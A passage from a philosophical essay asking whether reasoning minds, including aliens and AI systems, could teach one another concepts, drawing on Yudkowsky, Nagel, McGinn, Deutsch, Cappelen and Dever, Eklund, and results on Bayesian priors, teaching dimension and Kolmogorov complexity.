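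The Tortoise is not such a creature. When Achilles reaches a further statement, E, the Tortoise remarks, "Until I've granted that, of course I needn't grant Z," which is itself an inference. He also notices that each new statement has the same form as the last. He reasons well except at the one step Achilles wants him to take, and he could not have kept the argument going if he never drew any conclusions.

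### No argument convinces every possible mind

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, argued that for every argument, however convincing it seems to us, some possible mind would not accept it. He rejected the hope that any sufficiently advanced AI would discover the correct morality for itself. His reasoning applies equally to arguments in mathematics and science.

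He first considers only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. There are roughly 2 to the trillionth power of these, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. This doesn't establish much by itself, because some claims have no exceptions however many minds there are. For example, all of these minds can be specified in fewer than two trillion bits.

Yudkowsky's physical argument is better. Any thought must take place in a physical system. Suppose a transistor in a machine outputs +3 volts when the machine accepts a certain argument. Someone could build an almost identical machine with a trapdoor under the transistor, from which a little grey man climbs out at the right moment and changes the output to −3 volts. No law of physics forbids this, however good the argument is. Yudkowsky concludes that being compelled by an argument depends on how a mind processes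 it and is not a property of the argument itself.

Two minds can also reason correctly from the same evidence and reach different conclusions. Suppose both see someone draw four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. One puts the probability that the next ball will be red at 5/7, and the other puts it at 2/7. Both could be following the rules of probability, because they may have started with different priors, which are how likely a learner takes each hypothesis to be before it has any evidence. For instance, the second mind may have been certain from the start that the barrel held six red balls and six white ones, so two of the remaining seven would be red.

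Yudkowsky argues that removing every assumption from a mind would leave a rock, not a perfectly open-minded philosopher, so we could not settle such differences by stripping a mind bare and persuading it from scratch. His point fits well with Carroll's dialogue, since a rock would accept neither Achilles's premises nor his conclusion.

### Which minds matter

Mathematics would not be arbitrary just because a possible mind could reject it, though some people fear it would be. This follows from Frege's distinction between being true and being taken to be true. If a calculator displays 5 when someone enters 2 + 2, that is not evidence about arithmetic. There could likewise be a mind that no evidence would convince that the Earth is billions of years old, and this would not change the Earth's age. Yudkowsky did not deny any of this. He argued only that what makes a belief objective cannot be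 that the reasons for it would persuade every possible mind.

One could also fairly object that nobody who hoped for universal arguments expected to convince rocks or broken machines, and that they presumably meant arguments that would convince any reasonable mind. But the claim that such arguments exist then risks becoming true by definition. If we call a mind reasonable only when our arguments convince it, we could equally prove that all reasonable minds like ice cream by calling any mind that doesn't unreasonable.

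We can avoid this by describing a reasonable mind without mentioning any particular argument, for example as one that tends to form true beliefs from many kinds of evidence. If we then find that such a mind has to reason in some of the ways we do, we have discovered something about it. A natural candidate is *modus ponens*, the step from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q", which Achilles wanted the Tortoise to take.

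We have reason to expect that any alien that has managed to stay alive reasons at least partly as we do. A creature might want to live, know that drinking a certain poison would kill it, and conclude that it should drink the poison. If it reasoned like this about everything, it would soon die.

We can be less sure how far the agreement would extend. A creature could reason sensibly about food and poison but not about its own death, if the thought of dying would otherwise paralyse it. People sometimes ignore good arguments because accepting them would threaten their jobs. An alien might refuse, like the Tortoise, to draw conclusions that follow from what it accepts on a few subjects, but learn very well on the rest.

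Yudkowsky's machine shows that not every possible mechanism can be persuaded. The four-step argument doesn't require that they all can. It requires that every mind that counts as reasoning share some inference with us, because otherwise a human could never give it grounds for anything. The little grey man does not refute this claim, because producing a negative voltage is not enough to count as disagreeing. If the machine went on designing bridges with the theorem it had supposedly rejected, we would say that the transistor was faulty. To reject the theorem, the machine would have to treat it as false elsewhere in its thinking, for instance by refusing to use results that depend on it, and it would then be making an inference we recognise.

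This is a good argument, but philosophers disagree about how secure its conclusion is. Pearson (2011), in *Logic and Intelligibility*, contrasts Frege with Quine. On Pearson's reading, Frege thought that a being without logical ability could not think at all. Quine agreed that a translation is probably wrong if it makes people contradict themselves, but his reason was that it has them denying something obvious, as does a translation in which they keep calling red things blue. If Quine was right, we should expect to share simple inferences with aliens, but this is not guaranteed.

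Not just any shared inference would be enough for teaching either. A creature might be able to infer "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet" but make no other inference. We could hardly teach it anything, since a lesson has to be useful in cases the teacher never mentioned. The pupil must be able to apply something general to a new case, as when it learns that ice of a certain colour is thin and then keeps off the next patch of that colour.

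A sapient mind can probably apply general knowledge to a particular case, because acting for a reason usually involves doing so. Someone who shuts the window before the fireworks is applying what she knows about fireworks to tonight. So we have good reason to expect that an alien able to act on judgements would share this kind of inference, which is the kind lessons most depend on. It could still disagree with us about intuitionist logic or start with very different priors.

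## Could there be concepts a reasoning mind cannot be taught?

A pupil may be able to make every inference in a lesson and still be unable to form one of its concepts. As Wittgenstein noted, a teacher can't explain every word with other words, so her pupil must form some concepts from examples or practice. If a mind's makeup limits which concepts it can form, there may be subjects it can't learn from any teacher, even if it reasons well about everything else. Humans might be unable to learn some subjects from aliens for this reason.

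### Nagel's nine-year-olds

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel imagined people who permanently have the mental age of nine. They can talk, reason and learn a good deal, but presumably no teacher could get them to understand calculus. Nagel saw no reason why we could not be in the same position relative to more intelligent beings. Those beings might understand parts of reality that they could never explain to us.

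Nagel's claim that there may be things we could never conceive of depends on who "we" are. In *Nagel on Conceivability*, the philosopher Terence Edward (2009) notes that Nagel never defined the word, and infers from his examples that it covers anyone whose mental powers are not dramatically greater or smaller than Nagel's own. Edward also separates what a person can't conceive of yet from what she never could. Someone who has never seen snow may be unable to conceive of it falling until somebody shows her. But if she could grasp something only after a dramatic improvement in her mind, she would no longer be one of us when she grasped it. So Nagel's claim is that some things may be beyond every mind of roughly our ability, whatever its experience or schooling.

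Nagel thought the opposite view, that the universe contains only what we could conceive, seemed "crazily self-important" for such a small part of the universe to hold. He attributed this view to Davidson and called it a form of idealism, the doctrine that the world depends on minds. That label is doubtful because, as Edward points out in *Has Nagel uncovered a form of idealism?*, a person can believe that everything is the sort of thing humans could conceive and also that mountains and foxes would still exist if every mind vanished.

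### Mate in four

Nagel took his opponents to believe that general words like "exist" and "true" reach no further than our more specific ideas of what exists. On that view, the sentence "there are things we could never conceive" seems to make sense but doesn't. Yet one of the nine-year-olds could say it, and we know he would be right.

Edward complains that this only explains why Nagel's view is the natural one. Philosophers who reject the view already know it is natural, but believe they have a strong enough reason to give it up. Davidson's reason was that we can't understand truth apart from translation. He appealed to Tarski to support this, and Nagel never discusses that appeal. The complaint is fair, although a clear example can show that a conclusion is false before anyone finds the mistake in the argument for it.

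Edward has a different example, which also gives Davidson a reply. A child who knows the rules of chess sees a player resign and asks why. The players say the other side could have forced checkmate in four moves. They explain this on the board, but he can't follow. They test him and find that he never will, except in fairly simple positions. Yet he knows every word of the explanation, since it mentions only kings, moves and other things he has learned about.

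In a later note, *Thomas Nagel’s view that Davidson is an idealist*, Edward uses the child to separate two claims:

- Every true sentence in another language has a translation into ours. (Davidson believed this.)
- Everything that exists is something that one of us could conceive. (Nagel thought that Davidson was committed to this.)

The child's own language can express a truth that he will never understand. Similarly, superior beings might know truths that could be translated perfectly well into English but that no English speaker could follow. Davidson could therefore accept Nagel's conclusion without giving up any of his claims about translation.

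This is a good defence of Davidson, but like Mantykoski's reply about Williamson's Martians, it allows that an interpreter could translate an entire alien textbook and understand no more than before.

The chess child's difficulty also differs from the nine-year-olds'. They lack a concept, while he has all the concepts but can't hold enough moves in his head at once. A teacher might help him by drawing every line of play on a large sheet of paper, so that he could check them one at a time. It is much less clear what she could draw for someone who couldn't form the concept of a limit in calculus.

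### McGinn's case for cognitive closure

Cognitive closure means that a mind's makeup permanently prevents it from grasping certain concepts. It differs from ignorance, which teaching can remedy. Medieval doctors knew nothing about bacteria, but someone with a microscope could have taught them. Colin McGinn introduced the term in a 1989 article, "Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?", where he observed that a monkey may be able to grasp things a rat cannot, and a human things a monkey cannot. He saw no reason to think that human minds can grasp everything that other minds could.

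His main example was the problem of how a brain produces conscious experience. McGinn assumed that some natural property of the brain explains this, and argued that humans can't form a concept of that property:

1. By introspection, we are aware of our experiences, but not of how they depend on the brain.
2. By perception, with or without instruments, we find tissue, cells and electrical signals arranged in space. We never perceive the link between these and experience.
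3. Scientists do form concepts of things they can't perceive, but they do it by extending concepts of things they can. For example, they first thought of molecules as very small bodies. Extending our concepts of what we perceive in the brain will give us more physical concepts of the same general kind, and not the one we need.
4. We have no other way to form the concept, so the property is closed to us.

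The property itself would not be miraculous, and an alien with a different kind of mind might think it elementary. In the preface to *Problems in Philosophy*, McGinn (1993) calls the mind-body problem "objectively undistinguished among questions about nature". He says he came slowly and reluctantly to believe that many other philosophical problems are hard for the same reason.

The third step is the weakest. Physicists use concepts that have very little in common with anything we perceive. An electron's spin is not the turning of a tiny ball, and physicists arrived at the concept largely through mathematics. McGinn could answer that they still introduced spin to explain laboratory observations, whereas nobody observes another person's experience in a laboratory. But a scientist can observe what people report about their experiences, and it is hard to be sure that no theory of those reports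 could ever lead her to the missing concept.

Daniel Dennett objected that the comparison with monkeys is misleading, because a monkey that can't understand electrons isn't puzzled by them either. Humans at least understand the question about consciousness, which may be a sign that they could understand the answer. Edward's chess child shows that this doesn't follow, because the child understood his own question perfectly but couldn't understand the answer. An answer may also need more concepts than the question. People asked why the sun shines long before anyone had the concept of nuclear fusion.

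Even our own minds could have features that we can't conceive. Edward's paper on idealism notes that this is true of people with a permanent mental age of nine.

If McGinn is right, an alien could know how brains produce consciousness and be unable to teach it to any human. That alone would only slightly weaken the hope of mutual understanding, since the two sides could still teach each other chemistry. The hope would be much weaker if we could not understand most of what the alien cared about.

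### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks that nothing of the kind is closed to us. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that has an explanation. Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, an episode of his podcast, asked him why he expected artificial general intelligences to be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. Deutsch's argument goes roughly as follows:

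1. A human brain is a universal computer. Given enough time and memory, it can run any program that any other computer can run.
2. Its only limits as hardware are therefore speed and memory. If someone builds a machine that thinks faster, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking.
3. A special organ for some kind of thought would make no difference. Suppose someone is born without the part of the brain that people need to feel love. That part works by passing signals to the rest of the brain and changing the concentrations of chemicals, so an artificial device that computed the same signals and changes could take its place.
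4. People can also create new explanations, and there is no good reason to think that any explanation is beyond them.
5. So aliens and artificial general intelligences may differ from us in speed, memory and what they know, but they can't have a kind of understanding that is closed to us.

Deutsch contrasts this with the view of the astronomer Martin Rees, who thinks aliens might understand something beyond quantum mechanics that we can't, just as apes can't understand quantum mechanics.

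The first three steps are fairly secure if everything the brain does is a computation. But they also apply to a laptop, which is a universal computer apart from its limited memory and understands nothing when it runs a spreadsheet. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on the fourth step.

Patel asked what could show that some interesting problems are insoluble. Deutsch answered that no experiment could, because his claim is philosophical. He argued that people who call a problem insoluble usually don't explain why, and that without an explanation they could say the same about anything. They might as well claim that a robot had replaced Patel a minute ago and was reciting prepared sentences. Mathematicians, by contrast, have proved that some propositions are undecidable, and they can say exactly what this implies. Even if a law of physics contained a function that nobody could compute,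 Deutsch thinks we could call it *f*, study its properties and so understand the law, though we could make fewer predictions with it.

It is reasonable to ask why a reasoning mind could not be taught some concepts, and McGinn tried to explain why. Nagel did not, since he argued by analogy from minds weaker than ours. Deutsch would reply that the nine-year-olds in Nagel's analogy must be limited either by their hardware, which someone could improve, or by their knowledge, which they could add to.

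Part of the disagreement between Nagel and Deutsch comes from their different standards for what humans can understand. Nagel no longer counts a person with a greatly improved brain as one of us, while Deutsch counts whatever she can understand as something humans can understand. They could both be right if some concepts are beyond every present human but the same humans could understand them with better brains. Nagel's standard is more relevant here, because an alien that had to rebuild its pupils' brains before they could follow would be doing more than teaching them.

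### Patel's village idiot

Patel tested Deutsch's view against the abilities of real people. By his figures, between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level in a national survey of adult literacy, meaning they couldn't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether these people, or a "village idiot", could explain quantum computing or come up with the Deutsch–Jozsa algorithm, one of the first quantum algorithms. If not, he thought, people are not universal explainers.

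Deutsch agreed that some people have such severe brain damage that they would need better hardware. But he was sure that hardware could not be the problem for a quarter of the population. He blamed software, meaning what people know, want and are used to doing. His friend Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work of learning it. But some of Deutsch's relatives, who had to migrate to a very foreign place, quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. And someone who thinks in terms of pride, manliness and fear, where a physicist would think in terms of logic, would have to learn much of another culture before starting to learn about quantum computers.

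Patel found it mysterious that people would choose lower pay and worse test scores. He also pointed out that the IQs of identical twins adopted by different families are closely correlated, at about 0.8. Deutsch replied that an unmeasured influence might explain this. For example, adults might unknowingly treat four-year-olds differently because of something in their appearance, which identical twins would share.

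This is a weak reply by Deutsch's own standards, because anyone could appeal to an unmeasured influence to explain away almost any finding. But Patel's evidence is not decisive either. It shows how well people do in ordinary circumstances, and a person who can't read a deposit slip today might learn to with enough time, help and motivation. No survey has tested whether such people could learn quantum computing if they were patiently taught for ten years.

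Patel also challenged Deutsch with the example of a cat that climbs onto a worktop and jumps at a door handle to open the door, although it has never seen another cat do so. If this is limited creativity, then creativity comes in degrees, and humans may not have the highest. Deutsch denied that the cat is being creative. He thinks its genes supply a very sophisticated program for moving around in unfamiliar places, and that cats can't do simpler things that need creativity, such as telling a story. He argued that a dog caught in a bush only shakes itself because its program doesn't include making matters worse for a moment to get out. He may be right about cats, but his view depends on there being no middle ground between a clever program and unlimited creativity, and his examples don't establish that.

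Deutsch guessed that an ape's brain could run a fully human mind, but only after intricate changes to individual neurons, which he thought would be highly immoral to make. So in his view an ape could have human concepts, but couldn't learn them through ordinary lessons. A superior alien might say the same about us and its own concepts. Deutsch can rule this out only if human minds, unlike ape minds, can reach any other way of thinking by learning alone.

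The best evidence that a reasoning mind can be taught any concept comes from history. People whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering have learned quantum mechanics, which suggests that humans can learn an enormous range of concepts. It doesn't show that the range has no limit, because a creature with a limit could also keep learning for a very long time before reaching it.

### Carrying out the steps

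Another objection is that running a program is not the same as understanding what it does. Suppose someone gives Edward's chess child a chess program printed as simple instructions, and plenty of paper. With enough patience, he could follow every step correctly by hand and find the four moves, but still not see why his opponent was lost. John Searle made a similar point in 1980 about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the symbols, without understanding a word. Mathematicians are in a milder version of this position when they accept an AI's computer-checked proof before they understand it.

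If the child understood the checkmate, he could say whether it would still work with the knight one square to the left, and he might notice a similar trap in his next game. Working through the program gives him neither ability, although he could run it again for each new position.

One of Deutsch's two replies is that understanding has always relied on tools. In his book, he quotes Einstein's remark that he was cleverer with his pencil than without it. This is true, but Einstein still did the understanding himself, using what he had written to think further.

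The better reply is that the child is running the wrong program. If understanding is something a brain computes, there is a program for understanding the checkmate as well as one for finding it, and a universal computer can run both. But this doesn't explain how the program for understanding could become part of the child's own thinking. If someone simulated an alien mind in part of his brain, the alien might understand things that he still did not. If the alien's program replaced his, he would no longer be there to understand them. A pupil has to reach a new understanding from what he already knows and can do. So even if a computer can run any program, a mind running one program may not be able to reach every other by learning.

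Limited memory alone can put an idea out of reach. Someone who can hold only a few things in mind at once cannot grasp an idea that requires holding fifty. Teachers can often get around this limit by helping pupils group things together. A strong chess player sees a castled king as one thing where a beginner sees several pieces, which leaves the strong player room to think about more. But we can't assume that every idea can be divided up this way, and there are probably some concepts that humans could not acquire without better brains. Nobody knows which ones, so a pupil who fails to understand an alien's lesson should usually ask for another.

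### AI systems with alien content

The superior minds discussed so far have been imaginary. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) ask whether AI systems might already have alien content, their term for thoughts or meanings for which humans have no matching concept.

Their main example is a community in which people have started to die younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give an AI system medical records, weather reports, court rulings, traffic data and much else. It finds a crucial factor and identifies it in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor may turn out to be a disease nobody had named. But it may not fit "disease", "violence" or any other category we have, in which case we would hardly know what we were looking for.

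We would at least know that the system was sorting things into those that have the factor and those that don't. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a map-making system free to redesign its own methods. Its maps gradually take on strange geometries and mix space, time and politics, until nobody can recognise them as maps. Even if a system prints a familiar sentence like "Lucie is high risk", the words may stand for something that no English speaker means by them.

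To translate a sentence, we need one of our own with the same content, so translation fails if we have no such content. Cappelen and Dever give two reasons to doubt that Davidson's method of interpretation will always find a match, as a follower of Davidson would claim. First, we might see that an alien was sorting things intelligently but find that none of our categories matched its groupings. Second, the method works by attributing beliefs and desires, which some AI systems may not have, or may have only by analogy. The second reason applies less clearly to a sapient alien, since a being that acts for reasons must have something like beliefs and desires.

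We may lack a matching concept now but still be able to acquire one. Cappelen and Dever allow that we might learn the category from examples, in which case the system could teach us its concept. In *Alien Structure*, a review of a book by Matti Eklund, Mahant (2025) distinguishes the unfamiliar from the alien. We can make the unfamiliar familiar by examining and using it, but our concepts and categories fall short of describing the alien.

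Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, sorts Cappelen and Dever's examples accordingly:

- *Strange words of a familiar type.* The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green and observed before a certain date, or else blue. Words like this may be too odd for us to learn in practice, but they still describe things, as "green" does.
- *Sentences with unfamiliar parts.* These are true or false like ours, but what they contain is not names, descriptions or any other kind of expression we know.
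- *No truth conditions.* The system may have nothing that is true or false at all, and only, for example, instructions for adjusting probabilities.

Eklund calls a language alien only if it is like one of the last two. He also warns that how a language looks is weak evidence of whether it is alien. A language with sentences like "Socrates Plato" looks very strange until we learn that putting two names together means they belong to the same person. Conversely, a machine's perfect English might have an alien underlying structure.

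Eklund believes that alien languages are possible mainly because he sees no good argument against them. He connects them with AI because, if the linguist Noam Chomsky is right, humans learn to talk using inborn structures specific to language, whereas AI systems learn by general methods. A language that such a system developed for itself might therefore lack the structure that human languages share. He presents this as speculation and accepts that a general learner could also learn English with its usual structure.

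### Bridging and integration

Where translation fails, Cappelen and Dever propose two alternatives. One is *bridging*, which means finding a content of our own that corresponds to the alien one without being the same. The two contents may be similar, or they may overlap, as a description of a painting captures part of what the painting shows. They may also play similar roles. For example, we say "ouch" to express pain and "I am in pain" to report it. These differ in meaning, but someone who always took one for the other would get by quite well.

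To build a bridge of this last kind, we have to ask what the alien's contents do for it and find which of our contents do the most similar job for us. Cappelen and Dever admit that our usual account of what contents do, such as explaining actions and guiding how we judge one another's beliefs, is very human, and they hope to make it more general. They apply the idea to the rule that no AI may injure a human. If a system had no concept of injury, we could look for one of its concepts that depended on facts about human flourishing and played a related role.

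A bridge between two minds' concepts can be good enough for cooperation but may fail in new cases. Health officials might decide that the mysterious factor is "a sort of infection" and close the schools. This could work for years, until the factor appeared in a town where people had no contact with each other. By the standard of teaching, the officials would not have learned the system's concept, because they could not apply it correctly to cases the system had not sorted for them.

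*Integration* means acquiring the alien content ourselves. Suppose we introduce the word "gloobish" for whatever the system detects when its red light flashes. Cappelen and Dever distinguish two ways of doing this:

- We can define "gloobish" as "having the feature that makes the red light flash". This is easy, but it teaches us nothing. We could just as easily define "iliadic" to mean whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean, and understand no more Greek than before.
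- We can make "gloobish" stand for the feature itself by deferring to the system, as people defer to botanists about which trees are elms. The alien content would then belong to our language.

We may not be able to do the second. Deferring to someone may involve respecting her as a person who knows more, and Cappelen and Dever doubt that this makes sense for an AI system. Whether we can also depends on how the system's signals get their meaning. If it comes from causal contact with other users, we might join in by interacting with the system for long enough. But if the signals get their meaning from a convention of truthfulness and mutual trust, a system that can't take part in conventions could not share that one with us.

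Even if the deference works, it settles only what "gloobish" means. In the same way, many people who use the word "elm" can't tell an elm from a beech. To learn the concept fully, someone would have to study examples until she could pick out gloobish things herself. If no number of examples were enough, she would have to keep checking the red light.

### Knowing what "flurg" means

Eklund is interested in languages that differ from ours in structure. Human sentences typically present the world as objects that have properties. In IAI's *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, he mentions a language invented by the writer Jorge Luis Borges, in which "The moon rose above the river" becomes "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". Eklund thinks even this language is quite ordinary, since it only uses verbs where we use nouns. A really alien language would have expressions of a kind that no human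 language has. In his book *Alien Structure* (2024), he argues that we could describe what such a language represents, but that only the alien language could reflect its structure accurately.

Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, disagrees. Suppose we overhear angels using the word "flurg". We can introduce our own word, F, and say that it refers to whatever "flurg" refers to. Eklund had replied that F would not represent the thing the way the angels do. Richardson answers that we can also give F the structure of the angels' expression. Even the letter A could show the structure of the fact that Socrates is wise, if we let the crossbar stand for Socrates and the rest of the letter for wisdom. He admits that doing this for an alien language might be impossible in practice, but he sees nothing that makes it impossible in principle.

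Richardson concludes that human languages can represent anything that any language can. In his view, what makes a language alien is that understanding it takes mental abilities that human languages don't call for. He relies on a distinction between two kinds of understanding:

- *Direct understanding* is believing or entertaining what an utterance says when one hears it. A person who hears "the cat is on the mat" simply has the thought that the cat is on the mat.
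- *Indirect understanding* is knowing, believing or perceiving that the utterance means what it does.

He thinks humans could understand an alien language indirectly, but probably not directly. For example, there could be a language that its speakers understand directly only by forming mental images. Someone who never forms images could learn which image each sentence conveys without having the speaker's thought.

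Philosophers who favour the indirect account can say that this is all there is to understanding a language. But knowing that "Schnee ist weiss" means that snow is white is useful because we can already think about snow. Someone who knows only that "flurg" means what the angels mean by it is no better off than the person with the word "iliadic". Richardson suggests that we would know broadly what an alien word refers to. How useful that would be depends on what else we can find out.

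An alien teacher might teach a human pupil that flurgs gather near magnets, that heat destroys them and that a certain instrument clicks when one is close. If the pupil shares her basic inferences, he could conclude that there are none in a furnace and correct her if she absent-mindedly said there were. He could also predict what she would do about flurgs and translate many of her remarks about them into roughly equivalent English, but he still could not recognise one without the instrument.

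## What must teacher and learner share before the first lesson?

A pupil may accept a teacher's logic and be able to form all her concepts, but still learn the wrong thing from her examples because of what it expected before the lesson. Results from probability and learning theory show how much these expectations matter.

### Odds that no example can change

Wittgenstein's deviant pupil, who adds 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that, need not be reasoning badly. Suppose a learner follows the rules of probability perfectly. It starts by giving each possible rule a prior. When the teacher shows it an example, it multiplies the probability of each rule by how likely that rule made the example, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A learner that does this is called Bayesian, after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. Here is how one might respond to lessons in adding 2:

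| Rule | Prior | After every step up to 1000 | After seeing 1002 follow 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 up to 1000, then 4 | 0.9 | 0.946 | 0 |
| Add 2 up to 2000, then 4 | 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.98 |
| Add 2 always | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Rules that fail before 1000, such as doubling | 0.049 | 0 | 0 |

The first three rules all predict the 500 steps from 0 to 1000, so the learner multiplies their probabilities by the same number after each example. It initially thought "then 4 after 1000" was 900 times as likely as "add 2 always", and after 500 correct examples the odds are still 900 to 1. The learner is now more confident in the wrong rule than it was before the lesson, because most of the probability it gave to rules such as doubling has moved to that one. The odds also stay the same if the learner allows for mistakes by the teacher. If it thinks she makes one mistake in a hundred steps,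 each correct example is 99 per cent likely under all three rules.

One example from beyond 1000 refutes the learner's favoured rule, but the learner is then almost sure that the change will come at 2000. It is still easier to teach than Wittgenstein's pupil, because it treats 1002 as evidence against its rule.

Goodman's "grue" shows that the problem is not confined to numbers. An object is grue if it is green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before then. If the date is tomorrow, every emerald examined so far supports "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". The date in its definition doesn't make "grue" more artificial than "green", because someone who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" (blue and observed before the date, or green and not observed before then) would have to mention the date to define "green".

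Removing all the learner's leanings would make it as unteachable as Yudkowsky's rock. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that every method of learning relies on assumptions that help in some circumstances and cause failure in others, which is a basic lesson of machine learning. So the learner must favour some rules before the lesson, and the teacher has to hope they are roughly the ones she favours.

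### The fewest examples that will do

The teacher also needs to know which concepts the learner is considering. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, measured how much this matters. In their model, a concept sorts items into those it applies to and those it doesn't, and the learner has a list of concepts the teacher might mean. The teacher picks items and says whether the concept applies to each, until only one concept on the list fits. The *teaching dimension* of the list is the fewest examples she needs to teach its hardest concept.

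Suppose there are 100 stones on a table, and the pupil knows that a new word applies to exactly one of them. The teacher can teach the word by pointing at that stone and saying "yes". Now suppose the pupil also considers the possibility that the word applies to none of them. To teach that meaning, the teacher has to say "no" to all 100 stones, because after 99 of them the word could still apply to the last. No list of 101 possible meanings can be harder to teach, since every well-chosen example eliminates at least one wrong meaning. Goldman and Kearns proved that any list that reaches this limit contains one meaning whose removal would let the teacher teach any of the others with a single example.

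The number series has the same structure. Suppose the pupil's list contains "add 2 always" and, for every even number, a rule that switches to adding 4 at that number. The teacher could teach the rule that switches at 1000 with two examples, 998 followed by 1000 and 1000 followed by 1004. But the rule she wants to teach is "add 2 always", which is like "none of them". It is the only rule on the list that no finite set of examples can single out, because however far she continues the series, a later switch is still possible.

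Goldman and Kearns require the teacher's examples to work for any pupil whose guesses fit them, however it thinks. They wanted to exclude "collusion", such as a code agreed in advance in which pointing at the fifth stone means the fifth concept. Their model therefore suits a first meeting with aliens, where nobody has agreed on a code. The teacher doesn't need to know how the alien thinks, but she can go wrong if she misjudges which meanings it considers possible. Suppose she assumes that a word applies to only one of 100 stones, so she stops teaching after one "yes". If the alien thinks the word might also apply to a pair of stones, it still has 100 candidates, which are that stone alone and that stone paired with each of the other 99.

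Teaching becomes much easier if teacher and pupil also agree on which concepts to prefer. In the model in *Preference-based Teaching* (2017), the teacher doesn't have to rule out any concept that the pupil ranks below the right one. A pupil that assumes a word applies to nothing until it hears a "yes" needs no examples to learn "none of them". A pupil that assumes a rule stays the same until it sees a change will learn "add 2 always" almost at once. Csibra and Gergely describe infants who expect a demonstration to apply to other objects. This seems to be a preference of the same kind, but an alien might not share it.

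### When opinions merge

Different priors would matter less if enough lessons erased their effect. The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that this often happens. Suppose two Bayesian learners watch the same endless series of events, and neither gives zero probability to anything the other thinks possible. Then each gives probability 1 to their predictions about the whole future becoming arbitrarily close. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes this as agreement among all rational agents who are "not too opinionated".

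The learners can start very far apart. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* simulates two people watching a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time. At first one expects heads 11 per cent of the time and the other 89 per cent. After 600 tosses they expect about 64 and 65 per cent, though on some questions about the long run they are still up to 23 percentage points apart. (For a coin with one fixed bias, the guarantee comes from a different theorem.)

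The theorem applies to the learner in the table, which gave "add 2 always" a small but nonzero probability. The rules that switch later share the remaining probability, and the total for those that switch after a given point approaches zero as that point moves further out. If the teacher keeps giving examples, "add 2 always" must eventually become more probable than all the remaining rules combined. The theorem doesn't limit how many examples this takes, and a pupil with a strong enough preference for late switches would need more than anyone could give in a lifetime.

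A prior of zero is different, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Suppose an alien is certain that a signal from Earth is noise, with each pulse long or short as if decided by a fair coin toss. We send it a million long pulses. The alien is not surprised, since it thought this message as likely as any other of the same length, and it still gives the next pulse an even chance of being short. A listener who had given one chance in a billion to "they will all be long" would be almost certain of it after 50 pulses. The alien considered every message possible but gave zero probability to the pulses following a rule, so no number of pulses can convince it that they do.

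The alien makes no mistakes with probability and still learns nothing. If reasoning means drawing the right conclusions from one's evidence and starting point, this is a counterexample to the claim that any mind that can reason can learn from a teacher. One could object that a reasonable mind would never be so certain. That seems right about this alien, but *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, by Nielsen and Stewart, shows that the objection can't cover every case. When there are enough possibilities, such as all the exact lengths of time a boxing match could last, nobody can give each of them a positive probability. Some must get zero, and Nielsen and Stewart find no principle of rationality that would require two learners to assign zero to the same ones.

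They also worked out what happens when the condition on priors holds only in part. Suppose a pupil puts 70 per cent of its probability on possibilities that the teacher allows for, and 30 per cent on some that she has ruled out. As long as she can at least make sense of everything the pupil might observe, the pupil should expect a 70 per cent chance that the two will end up agreeing and a 30 per cent chance that they will end up disagreeing as much as possible.

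In the short run, the same evidence can even make sensible people disagree more. In one of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, two experts forecast an election between two parties, each with two possible candidates. One expert gives the first party a 5/12 chance of winning and the other gives it 7/12. Then both learn who won the primaries. The first expert thinks that party chose its weaker candidate and lowers its chance to 1/3, while the second thinks it chose its stronger one and raises its chance to 2/3. Similarly, a teacher's good example could make a pupil more wrong, even if the pupil reasoned correctly from what it already believed.

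### Whether simplicity is the same for everyone

Perhaps any two minds have similar priors because both favour simple rules, as Minsky's sparseness principle suggests. The invariance theorem of algorithmic complexity limits how much the choice of programming language can affect what counts as simple.

The complexity of something, in this sense, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose humans and aliens each have a universal programming language, one that can express any computation. We can then write a translator, a program in our language that runs programs written in theirs. If we put it in front of the aliens' shortest program for a sequence, we have a program in our language for the same sequence. So the sequence's complexity for us is at most its complexity for them plus the length of the translator, and the same holds in the other direction. Because the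 translator's length doesn't depend on the sequence, the complexity of anything in the two languages differs by at most a constant.

The constant may be large. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) quotes a guess by Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the theory's founders, that reasonable languages would differ "by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands". He thought the complexity of *War and Peace* was therefore well defined in practice, but a difference of hundreds of bits matters much more for a rule as short as "add 2 always". If a learner halves a rule's prior for each extra bit in its program, a difference of just under ten bits produces odds of 900 to 1. Two languages that Kolmogorov would have called reasonable could easily differ by that much in which of two rules for adding is simpler.

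Unreasonable languages can differ by far more. In *Defining Algorithmic Probability or Complexity in a Machine-Independent Way is Impossible*, Müller takes a string of a million coin tosses. The shortest program that produces it on an ordinary computer is almost certainly about a million bits long. He then describes a second computer that prints this string when given a 0, and runs any program for the first computer when given a 1 followed by that program. The second computer is just as universal as the first, and no program needs to be more than one bit longer on it, but the string's complexity falls to 1.

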